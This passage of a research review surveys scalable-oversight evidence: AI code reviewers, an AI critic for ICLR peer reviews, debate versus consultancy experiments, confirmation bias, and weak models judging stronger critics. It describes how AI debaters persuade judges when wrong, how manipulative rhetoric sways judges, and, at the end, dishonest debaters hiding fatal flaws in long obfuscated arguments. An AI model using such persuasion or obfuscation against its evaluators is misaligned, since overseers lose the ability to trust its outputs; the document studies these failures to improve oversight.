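| Reviewer | What the study counted | Share of comments |
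|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's reviewer (Trębacz and colleagues) | The author changed the code | 52.7% |
| AI reviewer at Beko (*Automated Code Review In Practice*) | Developers labelled the comment resolved | 73.8% |
| Four AI reviewers on GitHub (*Does AI Code Review Lead to Code Changes?*) | A language model judged the comment valid and addressed | 0.9–19.2% |
| Human reviewers in the GitHub study | The same | 60% |

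Some of the variation comes from the tools. On GitHub, programmers acted on 6.5% to 19.2% of AI comments about a particular block of changed code, but on only 0.9% to 4.2% of comments about a whole file. This fits the argument that criticism is easier to use when it is about a specific point, though the tools also differed in other ways.

None of these rates measures the share of comments that identified a real fault. *AI Code Review Requires Revision-Aware Evidence of Concern Resolution* (2026) distinguishes between applying a suggested edit, closing a discussion and repairing a fault. A programmer can close a comment without changing anything. Trębacz and colleagues report that fewer accepted changes later needed a bug fix, which is better evidence, but they give no figures. They also warn that teams may start to treat a review with no comments as a guarantee that the code is safe.

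Anthropic describes a case closer to an approved error. Its reviewer was checking a change to the encryption code in TrueNAS, an open-source storage system, and found an existing bug in neighbouring code. A mismatch between data types was silently wiping the stored encryption keys every time the system synchronised. Someone reading only the proposed change would have had little reason to look at that code. Trębacz and colleagues mention that using their reviewer inside OpenAI also exposed labelling inconsistencies in evaluation datasets that the company had trusted.

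### A critic for conference reviewers

The organisers of ICLR 2025, a large AI conference, tested an AI critic on the conference's peer reviewers. *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2025) describes the system, which was built on Claude Sonnet 3.5. It read each selected review alongside the paper under review and sent the reviewer private comments about an hour after they submitted the review. Two copies of the model drafted comments, a third merged them, a fourth removed inaccurate or petty ones, and a fifth formatted the result. Automatic tests then blocked some comments, such as those that only repeated the review. The reviewer could revise the review or ignore the comments.

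The researchers randomly selected about half of nearly 45,000 reviews for critique. Of the 18,946 reviewers who received comments, 26.6% revised their reviews, compared with 9.4% in the control group. The two groups aren't quite comparable, because the first excludes reviews that the system rated as already good enough. But the 5,031 revised reviews were 22.4% of all those selected, so the critic raised the revision rate by at least 13 percentage points.

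The revised reviews also seemed better. Two AI researchers compared 100 of them with the originals, without knowing which was which, and preferred the revised version 89% of the time. However, Thakkar and colleagues had picked these reviews from reviewers who adopted more than 60% of the comments they received, compared with about 18% across all reviewers. Revised reviews were also 80 words longer on average, and people tend to rate longer reviews more highly, so the 89% may overstate the improvement.

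Most of the comments asked reviewers to be more specific, and few concerned factual mistakes. The system rarely challenged a reviewer on facts because it had to be certain that the reviewer was wrong and quote the passage that proved it. In one case where it did, a reviewer had asked how a method performed on Llama, Meta's family of language models, and the system pointed out that the paper already contained results for Llama 2. The reviewer then asked for results on Llama 3 with a particular dataset.

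Reviewers' scores hardly changed. During the review period, 8.1% of reviewers who received comments edited at least one score, compared with 7.5% of the control group, and the average change in scores did not differ significantly. The conference accepted 32.3% of papers with at least one selected review and 30.8% of the others, a difference that could be due to chance. The critic never saw the scores and wasn't told to challenge them, so the study can't show whether these reviewers would have changed a wrong verdict if a critic had challenged it directly.

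## Whether a confident evaluator changes the verdict

Debate experiments are a better test than the ICLR study of whether confident people change their minds. Judges give a verdict before and after hearing the arguments, so researchers can count how many confident errors the arguments correct.

### Debates about COVID-19

Rahman and colleagues looked for judges with strong opinions. From 650 people in the United States, they chose 34 who held mainstream views on COVID-19 and 34 sceptics, who believed that the virus was man-made and that vaccines and masks were ineffective. Both groups judged factual claims, such as whether homemade cloth masks block aerosols less well than surgical ones, which a general belief that masks work doesn't settle.

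The judges took part in 448 consultancy sessions and 448 debates. In both, GPT-4o could cite reliable sources and misinformation, and the judges had no access to either.

| Judge's first confidence | Wrong verdicts corrected by debate | Right verdicts lost in debate | Wrong verdicts corrected by consultancy | Right verdicts lost in consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low (below 40) | 16 of 26 (61.5%) | 4 of 34 (11.8%) | 15 of 28 (53.6%) | 11 of 27 (40.7%) |
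| Moderate (40 to 70) | 35 of 70 (50.0%) | 18 of 89 (20.2%) | 33 of 71 (46.5%) | 31 of 87 (35.6%) |
| Strong (70 and above) | 23 of 69 (33.3%) | 21 of 160 (13.1%) | 31 of 74 (41.9%) | 43 of 161 (26.7%) |

In Rahman and colleagues' study, debate corrected about three in five of the errors that judges made with low confidence, but only one in three of those they made with strong confidence. If confidence made no difference, a gap that large would arise by chance only once or twice in 100 experiments. This calculation uses counts inferred from the reported percentages and treats sessions with the same person as independent.

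Debate barely improved the accuracy of strongly confident judges. It corrected 23 of their verdicts and made 21 correct ones wrong, raising their accuracy from 69.9% to 70.7%. Accuracy among judges with low confidence rose from 56.7% to 76.7%. Of the net gain of 31 correct verdicts across all judges, 29 came from those with low or moderate confidence. Holding debates only on these less confident verdicts would have kept nearly all of the benefit with about half as many debates.

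That is evidence against running a critic on every label and accepting whatever the evaluator then decides. The debates could still help identify which confident verdicts to check again. About 30% of the strongly confident first verdicts were wrong, compared with 52% of the 44 that judges later reversed.

Debate did better than consultancy mainly because judges abandoned significantly fewer correct verdicts in debates, at every level of confidence. The two methods did not differ significantly in how many errors they corrected at any level, even among strongly confident judges, where consultancy appeared to do better (p = 0.29).

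The comparison with consultancy is also somewhat biased towards debate, because everyone did consultancy first and Rahman and colleagues then picked 51 of the 68 people for the debates, preferring those who had engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well. This bias doesn't affect the comparison between confidence levels within the debates. But the claims people felt confident about may have differed in kind from the others, so we can't conclude from the figures that confidence itself made them resist changing their minds.

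Judges who kept a wrong verdict often became more confident in it. Among those with mainstream views who were wrong both before and after, average confidence rose by about 20 points in consultancy and 10 in debate. A failed critique may therefore make an error harder to find, since the evaluator has now considered an objection and feels more certain.

### An adviser who always disagrees

The consultancy sessions in which the consultant happened to oppose the judge come closest to pure critique in these data, because one model argued that the judge's verdict was wrong and nobody defended it.

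In 83 of these sessions, the consultant was right and the judge was wrong, and 74.7% of the judges changed to the right answer. In the other 140, the judge was right and the consultant was wrong, and 50.7% of the judges gave up a right answer. The consultant's opposition seems to have caused most of the corrections, because only 18.9% of judges who were wrong changed their verdict when the consultant agreed with them.

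So the judges responded more to true objections than to false ones, but not by much. Let *p* be the share of first verdicts that are right. A critic who always opposes the verdict then changes accuracy by

0.747(1 − *p*) − 0.507*p*.

This is positive only if *p* is below 0.747 / (0.747 + 0.507), or about 60%. The judges whom consultants opposed started at 62.8%, slightly above that threshold, and fell to 58.7%.

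The threshold below which opposition improves an evaluator's accuracy differed between the two groups. Sceptics abandoned 39.1% of their right verdicts when a consultant opposed them, while people with mainstream views abandoned 60.5%, so the threshold was higher for sceptics (about 65%) than for the mainstream group (about 56%). Sceptics started below their threshold, at 59.8% accuracy, and opposition raised this to 65.4%. The mainstream group started above its threshold, at 65.5%, and fell to 52.6%.

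Developers will usually want evaluators who are right far more than 60% of the time. If an evaluator is right on 90 of 100 labels and responds to criticism as these judges did, a critic who objects to every label would correct about 7 and spoil about 46. To correct more labels than it spoils, the critic would have to be at least six times as likely to object to a wrong label as to a right one. For an evaluator who is right 95% of the time, the ratio rises to about 13.

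These ratios are probably too pessimistic for code, where an evaluator can run a test and reject a false objection. Rahman and colleagues' judges had only the consultant's word, and the consultant was trying to persuade them even when it was wrong.

The figures for opposing consultants are not split by confidence. A rough estimate assumes that consultants opposed strongly confident judges about as often as they opposed everyone else, and that when the consultant agreed with them, these judges changed their verdicts as often as others did. On those assumptions, among strongly confident judges whom the consultant opposed, about two-thirds of those who were wrong changed their verdict, as did just over 40% of those who were right. In debates, the shares were 33% and 13%.

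If this estimate is roughly right, confident people are quite willing to change a verdict when nobody defends it. In a debate, one side always argues for what the judge already believes, which gives a confident judge reasons to keep a verdict whether it is right or wrong. A developer who lets the model that wrote an answer reply to its critic should therefore expect evaluators to reverse fewer wrong verdicts and fewer right ones.

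### Unfamiliar topics

Carro and colleagues published a larger experiment in October 2026, with 507 people and more capable debaters (two copies of Claude Opus 4.5). They chose ten scientific and technical developments that most people know little about, such as quantum computers and supersonic aircraft. About half the participants began with a false general belief about their topic.

Each participant then chose between two statements on a narrower question. One question was what the United States did about supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s. The true statement was that it banned them, and the false one was that it paid for research and then concluded they weren't viable. People who thought nobody had ever built a reliable supersonic aircraft would tend to choose the false statement.

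Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% among the 92 people who answered a question, read a debate about it, and answered again. The debates led 19 of the 54 people who were initially wrong to change to the right answer, and 4 of the 38 who were initially right to change to a wrong one.

Of the 80 people who talked to a consultant, 16 changed from wrong to right and 18 from right to wrong, so accuracy fell slightly, from 51.3% to 48.8%. But their average confidence rose from 57 to 73 out of 100, a larger rise than after debate.

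Carro and colleagues also compared judges who started with lower and higher confidence, using the median, 50 and 70 as cutoffs. Less confident judges gained 3.8 to 4.6 points more from debate. The difference was not significant at any cutoff, though it was in the same direction as in Rahman and colleagues' results.

The experiment can't reveal much about very confident errors, because the topics were unfamiliar and average confidence before the debate was only 58. Even with confidence this low, debate corrected just 35% of the wrong answers, close to the 33% that Rahman and colleagues found among strongly confident judges. Many doubtful people kept the wrong answer, though doubt may still make people more open to an argument.

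Confidence after a debate was a useful but imperfect sign of accuracy. Carro and colleagues pooled the judges from this experiment with those who later discussed their debate in a group, and 61.3% of the judges' answers after debate were right. The judges gave 28% of the answers with a confidence of at least 85, and 75% of those were right.

In another group, 89 people read a debate and then answered a different question about the same topic. Their accuracy was 58.4%, compared with 50.6% on the first question, but 58.4% was not significantly better than guessing. It remains unclear whether a debate that corrects one label also corrects the mistaken belief behind it. If the belief remains, the evaluator could make the same error on the next item.

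### What voting adds

The largest gains came from combining verdicts. Carro and colleagues grouped the answers of people who had read the same debate, making 72 groups of three. The majority was right in 43.1% of groups before the debate and 62.5% after it. Weighting votes by confidence raised these figures to 45.8% and 65.3%.

Part of this improvement is arithmetic. If each person is right with probability *p*, independently of the others, a majority of three is right with probability

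3*p*² − 2*p*³.

If a debate raises individual accuracy *p* from 0.45 to 0.60, the majority's accuracy rises from about 0.43 to about 0.65, even though nobody has become more willing to change a verdict. Voting magnifies a debate's effect when the debate moves the average person's accuracy from slightly below half to slightly above. The argument for juries is limited because if most people keep the same confident error, a vote will keep it too.

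In one experiment, 127 people read a debate, answered again, and then talked it over in small groups. The discussion did not improve their accuracy, as 80 of them were right before it and 79 were right afterwards.

### Model judges with false beliefs

Carro and colleagues also ran the experiment on models, which they instructed to hold either a true or a false general belief about each topic. A judge with a false belief usually began with the wrong answer to the narrower question. The debate then made some of these judges worse:

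| Judge told to hold a false belief | Right before debate | Right after debate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 13.1% | 8.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 16.7% | 5.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3.5% | 20.2% |

Debate tended to strengthen whatever belief Claude Sonnet 4 started with, while a single consultant, right half the time, moved it both toward and away from the correct answer. With consultancy, the judge's accuracy rose from 11% to 21% when its initial belief was false and fell from 92% to 75% when it was true. Rahman and colleagues' confident judges showed a similar contrast between consultancy and debate.

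However, a false belief given in an instruction differs from one that a model has learned. The judge had instructions to answer from the assigned point of view, but to revise it if the debate gave strong enough reasons. A model that kept the wrong answer may just have been following the first instruction. Rahman and colleagues gave GPT-4o judges the backgrounds and COVID-19 beliefs of their human participants, and these judges reached 78.5% accuracy after debate when the debaters knew those details. The humans reached 70.1%.

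Results were still mixed when the models were not assigned a belief. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, which was not quite significant, and the much smaller Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Stronger models have since overtaken all of these judges, so the figures serve more as a warning about using weak judges than as a guide to current ones.

A model judge's verdict may depend more on how many other judges agree with it than on how confident it is. Carro and colleagues had panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 discuss a debate they had all read. Judges in the minority switched sides 25.1% of the time, compared with 8.2% for those in the majority. When the panel had to agree, minority judges switched 53.8% of the time. Minority judges with true beliefs had reported slightly higher confidence than those with false beliefs, but they switched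 at least as often. If a developer uses several copies of one model as critics, a judge may change its verdict because of how many critics there are.

### When the evaluator has already seen an answer

The judges in these experiments brought their own beliefs. Evaluators of AI output often start from the model's answer instead, and may assume it is right because the model usually is. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) studied this situation in *Confirmation bias*. Confirmation bias is the tendency to favour evidence that supports existing beliefs.

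The 192 participants each answered four two-choice questions, on contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. An early OpenAI model had answered exactly three of each person's four questions correctly, and participants knew it was usually but not always right. They first gave their own answers, then questioned the model, and then answered again. Half also read arguments for both answers before talking to the model.

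Participants' accuracy rose from 55% to 71% after the conversations, but they would have been right 75% of the time if they had always accepted the model's original answers. When the model's answer was wrong, participants reached the right one in 72 of 192 cases, or 38%. When it was right, they agreed with it about 82% of the time, a rate inferred from the overall figures.

Reading both arguments made people less deferential to the model. The odds they gave to its answer roughly tripled during the conversation, but rose almost fivefold among people who had not read the arguments. Readers of the arguments were also more accurate when the model was wrong. Recchia and colleagues had not planned that comparison, so it needs repeating, but the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

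The arguments had no significant benefit overall. The model was wrong on only a quarter of the questions, so even a gain of 16 points on those would have raised total accuracy by only 4 points. People who read the arguments also had confidence that matched their accuracy less well. An argument for the other side seems to correct some misplaced trust, but its value, like that of a critic who always disagrees, depends on how often that trust is misplaced.

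The 72 successes suggest how people escape a wrong answer. In 20 of them, the model had switched to the right answer during the conversation. In 40 others, the participant drew out contradictions, pieced together the answer from several replies, or did both. Many of these participants had found a concrete problem with the model's replies, which is what a critic would ideally supply.

In a second experiment, participants read long answers written by GPT-4 and looked for evidence online. One group also received GPT-4's guidance on how to research its claims. Both groups became more confident in the answers after this research, even when the answers were wrong. Someone who starts from a fluent, detailed answer may search for its claims and find pages that seem to agree. Asking a confident evaluator to check again could therefore make them more confident in an error, unless a critic says what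 to check.

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) stress in the published version of *Confirmation Bias* that they tested only simple procedures, and that their results provide little evidence about whether people can supervise stronger models in other ways.

### Two psychological findings about confidence

Psychologists have found in careful experiments that people correct confident errors especially well, but also that confidence makes people ignore contrary evidence. These findings lead to opposite expectations about whether critique will change a confident evaluator's verdict.

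*The correction of errors committed with high confidence* (Butterfield and Metcalfe, 2006) describes an experiment first reported in 2001. People answered general-knowledge questions and rated their confidence. After each mistake, a computer showed them the correct answer. When asked the questions again, they corrected 61% of their low-confidence errors, 81% of their medium-confidence errors and 87% of their high-confidence errors. Psychologists now call this the hypercorrection effect. The researchers had expected the opposite, because confident answers should be the most firmly fixed in memory.

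Surprise seems to be part of the explanation. In later experiments, Butterfield and Metcalfe played a tone while the correct answer was on the screen. People noticed the tone less often when they had just made a confident error, because the correct answer had taken more of their attention. People also tend to be confident about subjects they know well, and that knowledge makes a correct answer easier to learn.

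People often still remember the old error after being corrected, though. When they could list three possible answers at the second test, they included their original mistake for 77% of high-confidence errors and 51% of low-confidence ones. *The hypercorrection effect persists over a week, but high-confidence errors return* (Butler, Fazio and Marsh) found both the benefit and a return to old errors after a week. An evaluator who accepts a correction might later repeat the error on a similar item.

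Rollwage, Loosen and colleagues (2020), in *Confidence drives a neural confirmation bias*, found the resistance to contrary evidence in a much simpler task. People watched a cloud of moving dots, decided whether it was drifting left or right, and rated their confidence. They then saw a second cloud, which always moved in the same direction as the first, and decided again. Anyone who had been wrong could therefore use the second cloud to correct the mistake.

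The researchers also changed the dots in a way designed to raise people's confidence without making them more accurate. Confidence rose in all three experiments, and the people whose confidence rose most also showed the largest drop in changes of mind. In one experiment, brain activity recorded during the second sample tracked evidence that supported a confident decision but largely did not track evidence against it. The experiments were small, with 23 to 28 people each, but *Neural Mechanisms Underlying Metacognitive Processes in Sequential Decision-Making* reports the same pattern in behaviour, even after allowing for accuracy and the strength of the evidence.

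In *Confirmation bias through selective readout of information encoded in human parietal cortex*, people estimated where a series of visual signals was coming from and made a provisional choice halfway through. Their brains still precisely encoded later evidence against that choice, but the evidence had little effect on their final estimates. This is a more hopeful account, because if the brain still encodes the evidence, people may be able to correct for the bias deliberately, for example by having to answer an objection before they confirm a verdict.

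### Which of the two a critique resembles

In the quiz, people learned they were wrong when the computer gave the correct answer, which they had no reason to doubt. In the dots task, people had to interpret the new evidence themselves. A critique can resemble the quiz if the evaluator can settle the objection, or the dots task if it can't.

Metcalfe and Eich (2019) came close to testing this in *Memory and truth*. They repeated the quiz with students at Columbia University, but some of the answers the computer showed were false. In three of the five experiments, the students did not know which ones, but in the other two, the computer identified the false answers.

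| What students knew about the computer's answer | Errors corrected after a true answer | Right answers kept after a false one |
|---|---|---|
| Whether it was true | 63% to 66% | 85% to 99% |
| Only that it might differ from their own | 42% to 56% | 60% to 87% |

In the last part of each experiment, students had to give the factually correct answer. In the experiments where they knew which of the computer's answers were true, they were still more likely to correct their confident errors than their hesitant ones, with correlations between initial confidence and correction of 0.25 and 0.35. In the experiments where they did not know, this advantage almost disappeared, with correlations between 0.08 and 0.10.

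So hypercorrection seems to depend largely on trust in the source. Metcalfe and Eich cite *Belief in corrective feedback for common misconceptions* (Rich, van Loon and colleagues, 2017) as further evidence that feedback works better when people believe it. An AI critic that sometimes invents problems is like the computer that nobody vouched for.

Confidence did not make the students' errors harder to correct, although Rollwage and colleagues' results might suggest that it would. Students who saw a false answer after giving a right one were also more likely to return to their own answer if they had been confident in it. They apparently had some knowledge, beyond the confidence they reported, that helped them recognise a false correction.

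Students remembered a false replacement better after a confident error than after a hesitant one. So when a critic proposes a new answer or rating, an evaluator who accepts that the old one was wrong may adopt another wrong one.

The students saw a single word for two seconds, with no argument for it, so the experiments may understate what a reasoned critique can do. In *Refutations in science texts lead to hypercorrection of misconceptions*, van Loon, Dunlosky and colleagues (2015) found that explanations of why a belief is wrong corrected confident misconceptions especially well. But readers have good reason to trust a science text, so the result doesn't show how much of the correction came from the argument and how much from trust in its source.

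Rahman and colleagues' debates resemble the dot task more than the quiz. The judges could not open the sources, each debater contradicted the other, and the share of errors corrected fell as confidence rose. The /safedir example is closer to the quiz, because a rater who tests the path doesn't have to trust the critic, and may remember the result better because they were so sure the code was safe. This is an inference from several different tasks, since none of these experiments gave the same confident people both kinds of objection. Still, it gives developers a reason to prefer critics that supply a test result or a quoted source.

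A developer can also bring in a second reviewer, like those McAleese and colleagues used, instead of asking the first rater to change their mind. In the two brain studies, the bias followed a choice the person had already made, and a second reviewer has no earlier verdict to defend. But if the reviewer shares the first rater's misconception, they may be just as ready to reject a correct objection.

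## Whether the evaluator can tell a sound critique from an unsound one

A second reviewer still has to decide whether the critic is right. They can infer little from the existence of an objection, because a model asked to find faults will nearly always report some. Pradhan and Goley (2026), in *Trust, but Don't Verify*, gave six models single statistical claims to review, some valid and some impossible. All six criticised every valid claim.

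The content of an objection can be more informative. One of the impossible claims gave a customer retention rate to within 0.03 percentage points, which is too precise for its sample of 2,400. Each model named that fault in at least 95% of its reviews. Another claim gave a p-value too small for the test said to have produced it. No model named that fault in more than 23% of its reviews, though all of them still found something to criticise.

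Models differ in how readily they object. *A Human-in-the-Loop, LLM-Centered Architecture for Knowledge-Graph Question Answering* (2026) describes a test in which a version of DeepSeek-R1 flagged 7 of 15 correct database queries as defective, Claude 3.7 Sonnet flagged 5, and o3-mini flagged none. The test used old models and a tiny sample. *MMPCBench* (2026) tests models that read both text and images, and reports that those that catch more errors can also raise more false alarms.

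Some false alarms are easy to dismiss. In *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization* (2025), eight models judged short programs. When they rejected correct code, the most common reason (33% of cases) was that they had invented a fault, as CriticGPT sometimes did. They criticised statements that weren't in the program, or said it ignored a requirement that it met. A reviewer can catch the first kind of error by looking for the statement.

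The critic's own rating of how serious a fault is may not help the evaluator much in telling sound critiques from unsound ones. In Song's experiment with planted errors, reviewers from other model families called 70.0% of their correct findings major or critical, but also 54.7% of the 1,995 complaints that matched no planted error. Claude, reviewing its own model's work, gave more informative ratings, calling 54.5% of its correct findings and 28.2% of its unmatched complaints major or critical. Some of the unmatched complaints may have been about real faults that Song hadn't planted. Others came from gaps in the reviewer's knowledge, including at least 136 that seem to have said a Claude-specific feature or tool didn't exist.

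### False alarms on confident labels

Even a fairly good critic will mostly raise false alarms if few labels are wrong. Suppose a critic finds the real flaw in 80% of wrong labels and raises a false alarm on 20% of right ones. These are made-up rates, applied here to 1,000 labels:

| Wrong labels | Sound objections | False alarms | Share of objections that are sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 400 | 100 | 80% |
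| 200 | 160 | 160 | 50% |
| 100 | 80 | 180 | 31% |
| 50 | 40 | 190 | 17% |
| 10 | 8 | 198 | 4% |

In general, if a share *e* of labels is wrong, and the critic finds the flaw in a share *s* of those and raises false alarms on a share *f* of the rest, the share of its objections that are sound is

*es* / (*es* + (1 − *e*)*f*).

This matters most for confident errors, because confident verdicts are usually right more often than doubtful ones. In Jain and colleagues' fact-checking data, about 111 of the 280 doubtful verdicts were wrong, compared with about 125 of the 1,638 confident ones. With the same hypothetical critic, about 72% of the objections to doubtful verdicts would be sound, but only about 25% of the objections to confident ones. An evaluator who noticed this pattern would have good reason to doubt objections to confident verdicts, even the sound ones.

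Reducing false alarms would help more than catching more errors. If the critic raised false alarms on 2% of correct labels instead of 20%, about 77% of its objections to the confident verdicts would be sound. Even if it found only half of the errors, 67% of those objections would be sound. A developer who wants confident evaluators to take objections seriously may therefore do better with a critic that can report finding no error.

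### Evidence that the judge could not see

Early debate experiments mostly tested an easier skill than telling sound critiques from unsound ones. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), and in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) by Khan and colleagues, judges answered questions about a long text that only the debaters had read. Judges were more accurate with debate than with consultancy, but this may be partly because the debaters gave them facts from the text. Elasky and colleagues note in their review of this work that debate's advantage shrinks when judges can see the text.

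*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024) extended the comparison to mathematics, code, logic and questions with images, and found smaller gains over consultancy. These results are closer to the situation of evaluators who label code or mathematics, since they usually have the whole answer in front of them and need help checking it.

### A stronger critic and a weaker judge

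Elasky and colleagues tested this with five pairs of models. In each pair, two copies of the stronger model acted as proposer and critic, and the weaker model judged the answer. The tasks were 976 programming-contest problems and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, in which a model has to infer a rule from example grids and draw the next grid exactly. The judge could see the problem and the answer but could not run the code.

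The researchers scored judges by macro-F1, because accuracy can flatter a judge that accepts everything. For each of the two labels, F1 is

2*TP* / (2*TP* + *FP* + *FN*),

where *TP* counts the times the judge gave that label correctly, *FP* the times it gave it wrongly, and *FN* the times it should have given it and didn't. Macro-F1 is the average of the two scores. If 70 of 100 answers are right and a judge accepts all of them, its accuracy is 70%. But its F1 is about 82% for "correct" and 0 for "incorrect", so its macro-F1 is only 41%.

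Debate raised macro-F1 in three pairs and made no significant difference in the other two. The arrows in the table show the change from consultancy to debate.

| Stronger model and judge | Task | Change in macro-F1 | Wrong answers accepted, as a share of all answers | Correct verdicts that the judge had checked for itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 points | 16.0% → 8.7% | 99% → 98% |
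| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 points | 18.3% → 8.3% | 88% → 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 points | 27.7% → 18.5% | 100% → 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 points | 13.5% → 13.5% | 82% → 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 points | 13.3% → 14.9% | 67% → 53% |

In the three successful pairs, false acceptances fell by 7.3 to 10 percentage points, while false rejections changed little. The judges still missed many errors. The figures imply that Opus 4.5 accepted 33 of 47 wrong answers after consultancy and 22 after debate.

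In the successful pairs, the critic classified answers better than the judge did alone, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two pairs, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge often just summarised the critique.

In one programming problem, a judge used a critique well. The task was to build a tree with *n* nodes whose subtree sizes add up to *s*. The smallest possible sum is 2*n* − 1, but the proposed code rejected *s* only if it was below *n*. Working alone, the judge traced the problem's examples, found nothing wrong and accepted the code. After the critic pointed out the true minimum, the judge worked out the minimum again and tried a small case that neither debater had run. With three nodes the sum must be at least 5, so the code should have rejected *s* = 3.

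The gpt-oss judge failed on a simpler case. The critic correctly objected that a program gave the wrong answer for *n* = 0, though it misstated what the program would print. The judge wrote a table in which the program handled *n* = 0 as a special case, but the program had no such case. Despite the correct objection, the judge accepted the wrong answer with a stated confidence of 0.99.

### Did the judges reject bad critiques?

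These results show that some judges can use a sound critique, but they offer little evidence that judges can reject an unsound one, because a judge could have done well by always believing the critic. The critic was free to agree with an answer, so it raised few mistaken objections. In the Gemini pair, it objected to 36 of the 120 answers and was wrong about only one of them. In the Opus pair, 2 of its 25 objections were wrong.

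Copying the critic's verdicts would have been about as accurate as using the judge's. Opus 4.5 made 23 errors on 119 puzzles after debate, and its critic had made 26. The Gemini judge made 10 errors and its critic 11. On code, the larger Qwen judge misjudged 12.1% of answers, and its critic misjudged 10.7%. A developer who already knew that the critic was better could have used its verdicts as labels without running the judge.

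The critics' objections were less reliable on code, where about 85% were right in the larger Qwen pair and 67% in the smaller one. These rates were also higher because the proposers were often wrong, on about 26% to 40% of answers. If only 5% of answers had been wrong and the larger Qwen critic had behaved the same way, 45% of its objections would have been right.

False alarms about code can be hard to reject without running the code. In one debate, a critic traced a correct program by hand, skipped a counter update, and reported that the program printed −1 where it should print 3. The proposer pointed out the skipped update, but the critic repeated the same trace. A judge that can't run the program has to redo the whole trace to see who is right.

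Telling the judge to be more suspicious didn't work well. The original instructions asked the judge to distrust the proposer's defence and check the code independently. In one debate, both debaters correctly said the code worked, but the judge rejected it because of a bug that the preceding line of code prevented. When Elasky and colleagues removed these instructions for the larger Qwen pair, the judge's score after consultancy rose by about 8 points. The benefit of debate fell from 14.0 points to 7.3, and they consider the lower figure more reliable. With gpt-oss, however, the shorter instructions lowered scores, partly because the judge more often gave its verdict in an unreadable format.

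The critic also helped less when Elasky and colleagues replaced the 35B judge with the better 122B model. The benefit fell to 3.3 points with the original instructions and to a non-significant 1.9 points with the shorter ones. This fits their explanation, since the critic now had little advantage over the judge.

Later rounds of argument rarely changed the verdict. In the successful pairs, judges who saw only the answer and the critic's first message agreed with judges who saw the full debate 94% to 99% of the time. For the larger Qwen pair, the short version used about half as many tokens. Adding a second consultant did not make consultancy match debate, so the benefit came from the critic and not simply from more text.

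In *When does debate help a weak judge?*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal warn that five pairs are too few to establish a general rule. The three successful pairs were also the most capable, and both conditions failed together in the other two, so the experiment can't show which condition matters more. The figures on checking come from one model's reading of the transcripts, and no human verified that reading. Elasky and colleagues advise developers to test a small labelled sample first to see whether the critic beats the judge and whether the judge checks what it is told.

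That sample needs reliable labels. In an earlier experiment by the same group, debate seemed to make a judge accept 90% of wrong answers, up from 30% when it saw the answer alone. The researchers traced this to faulty tests in the benchmark. One task asked for a range of dates including both ends, so 1 to 10 January should give ten dates, but the test passed only answers with nine. A critic who attacked a correct ten-date answer would have counted as right.

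### What sways judges who cannot check

The judges in Liu and colleagues' detective debates had almost nothing to check the arguments against, because they read the debate but never the story. The debaters had to keep to the story's facts, but each chose which facts to stress and how to interpret them. The 369 judges named the culprit slightly more than half the time, about as often as they would have by guessing.

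In debates preselected for swaying model judges, the shift towards the side that used manipulative rhetoric was 8.6 points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). None of the four techniques had a significant effect when analysed separately.

Speaking order mattered more than the rhetoric. Judges were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the culprit spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. In debates without manipulation, the figures were 75% and 32%. A critic normally speaks after the answer it attacks, so a similar effect could make evaluators too ready to keep the original answer. But these debates were about detective stories and had two equal sides, and the effect may be weaker when one side can point to a specific mistake.

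The judges' accuracy barely varied with their confidence, and those who rated their confidence at 6 or 7 out of 7 were right less than half the time. These confident judges were also somewhat more likely to side with the manipulated speaker, although that result was only just significant. In Carro and colleagues' debates about technology, by contrast, three-quarters of the most confident answers were right. Developers therefore can't assume that an evaluator who still feels sure after a debate has weighed the arguments well.

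Judges weren't good at spotting manipulation. They reported biased arguing in 55% of the manipulated debates and 49% of the others. The 88 people who correctly named the manipulated side were less likely to vote for it (48%, compared with 63% of the rest), but they were hardly more accurate. This makes sense, because the manipulated side was right about half the time, so distrusting it would hurt about as often as it helped.

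Attention to physical evidence may be more useful. Of the judges who explained their verdict mainly by physical evidence, 77% were right, compared with 46% of the others. In a story about a stolen necklace, 29 of the 34 who relied on such evidence were right, compared with 4 of the 16 who didn't. Many of those 16 suspected a colonel whose baggy suit had large pockets, and overlooked heel marks that pointed to the thief. In another story, though, judges who relied on physical evidence did slightly worse than the rest. The overall difference may partly reflect which stories were easy.

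Model evaluators can also be swayed by the appearance of rigour, even when they can check for errors. Pradhan and Goley showed models a workplace chat in which four sources gave different estimates, and asked for a single best estimate. One source disagreed with the other three and described a sensible method. Adding valid statistics made the models rely on that source more, and adding impossible statistics increased their reliance by about 74% as much. The models had often identified the same kinds of errors when they reviewed a claim by itself.

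Some models flagged the problem but still followed the source. Claude Sonnet 4.5 questioned the impossible confidence interval in 29% of its written reasoning traces, and in about half of those it still endorsed the source. An evaluator that reads several critiques at once may therefore need to check each one separately before reaching a verdict.

Pradhan and Goley also told the models to check whether the statistics were consistent. They conclude that such instructions produced general scepticism, because every model that relied less on the impossible statistics also relied less on the valid ones. Their figures suggest that some models did distinguish between the two slightly. On a scale where 1 means following the source completely and 0 means following the others, Claude Opus 4.5's reliance on the source fell by 0.24 when its statistics were impossible and by 0.05 when they were valid.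 For Sonnet 4.5, the two drops were about equal.

### A flaw that nobody can find

Sometimes a critic knows that an answer is wrong but can't say where the mistake is. Barnes and Christiano called this the *obfuscated arguments problem* in *Debate update* (2020). In their tests of debates between people, they found that a dishonest debater could often build a long argument with a fatal flaw that neither side could locate.

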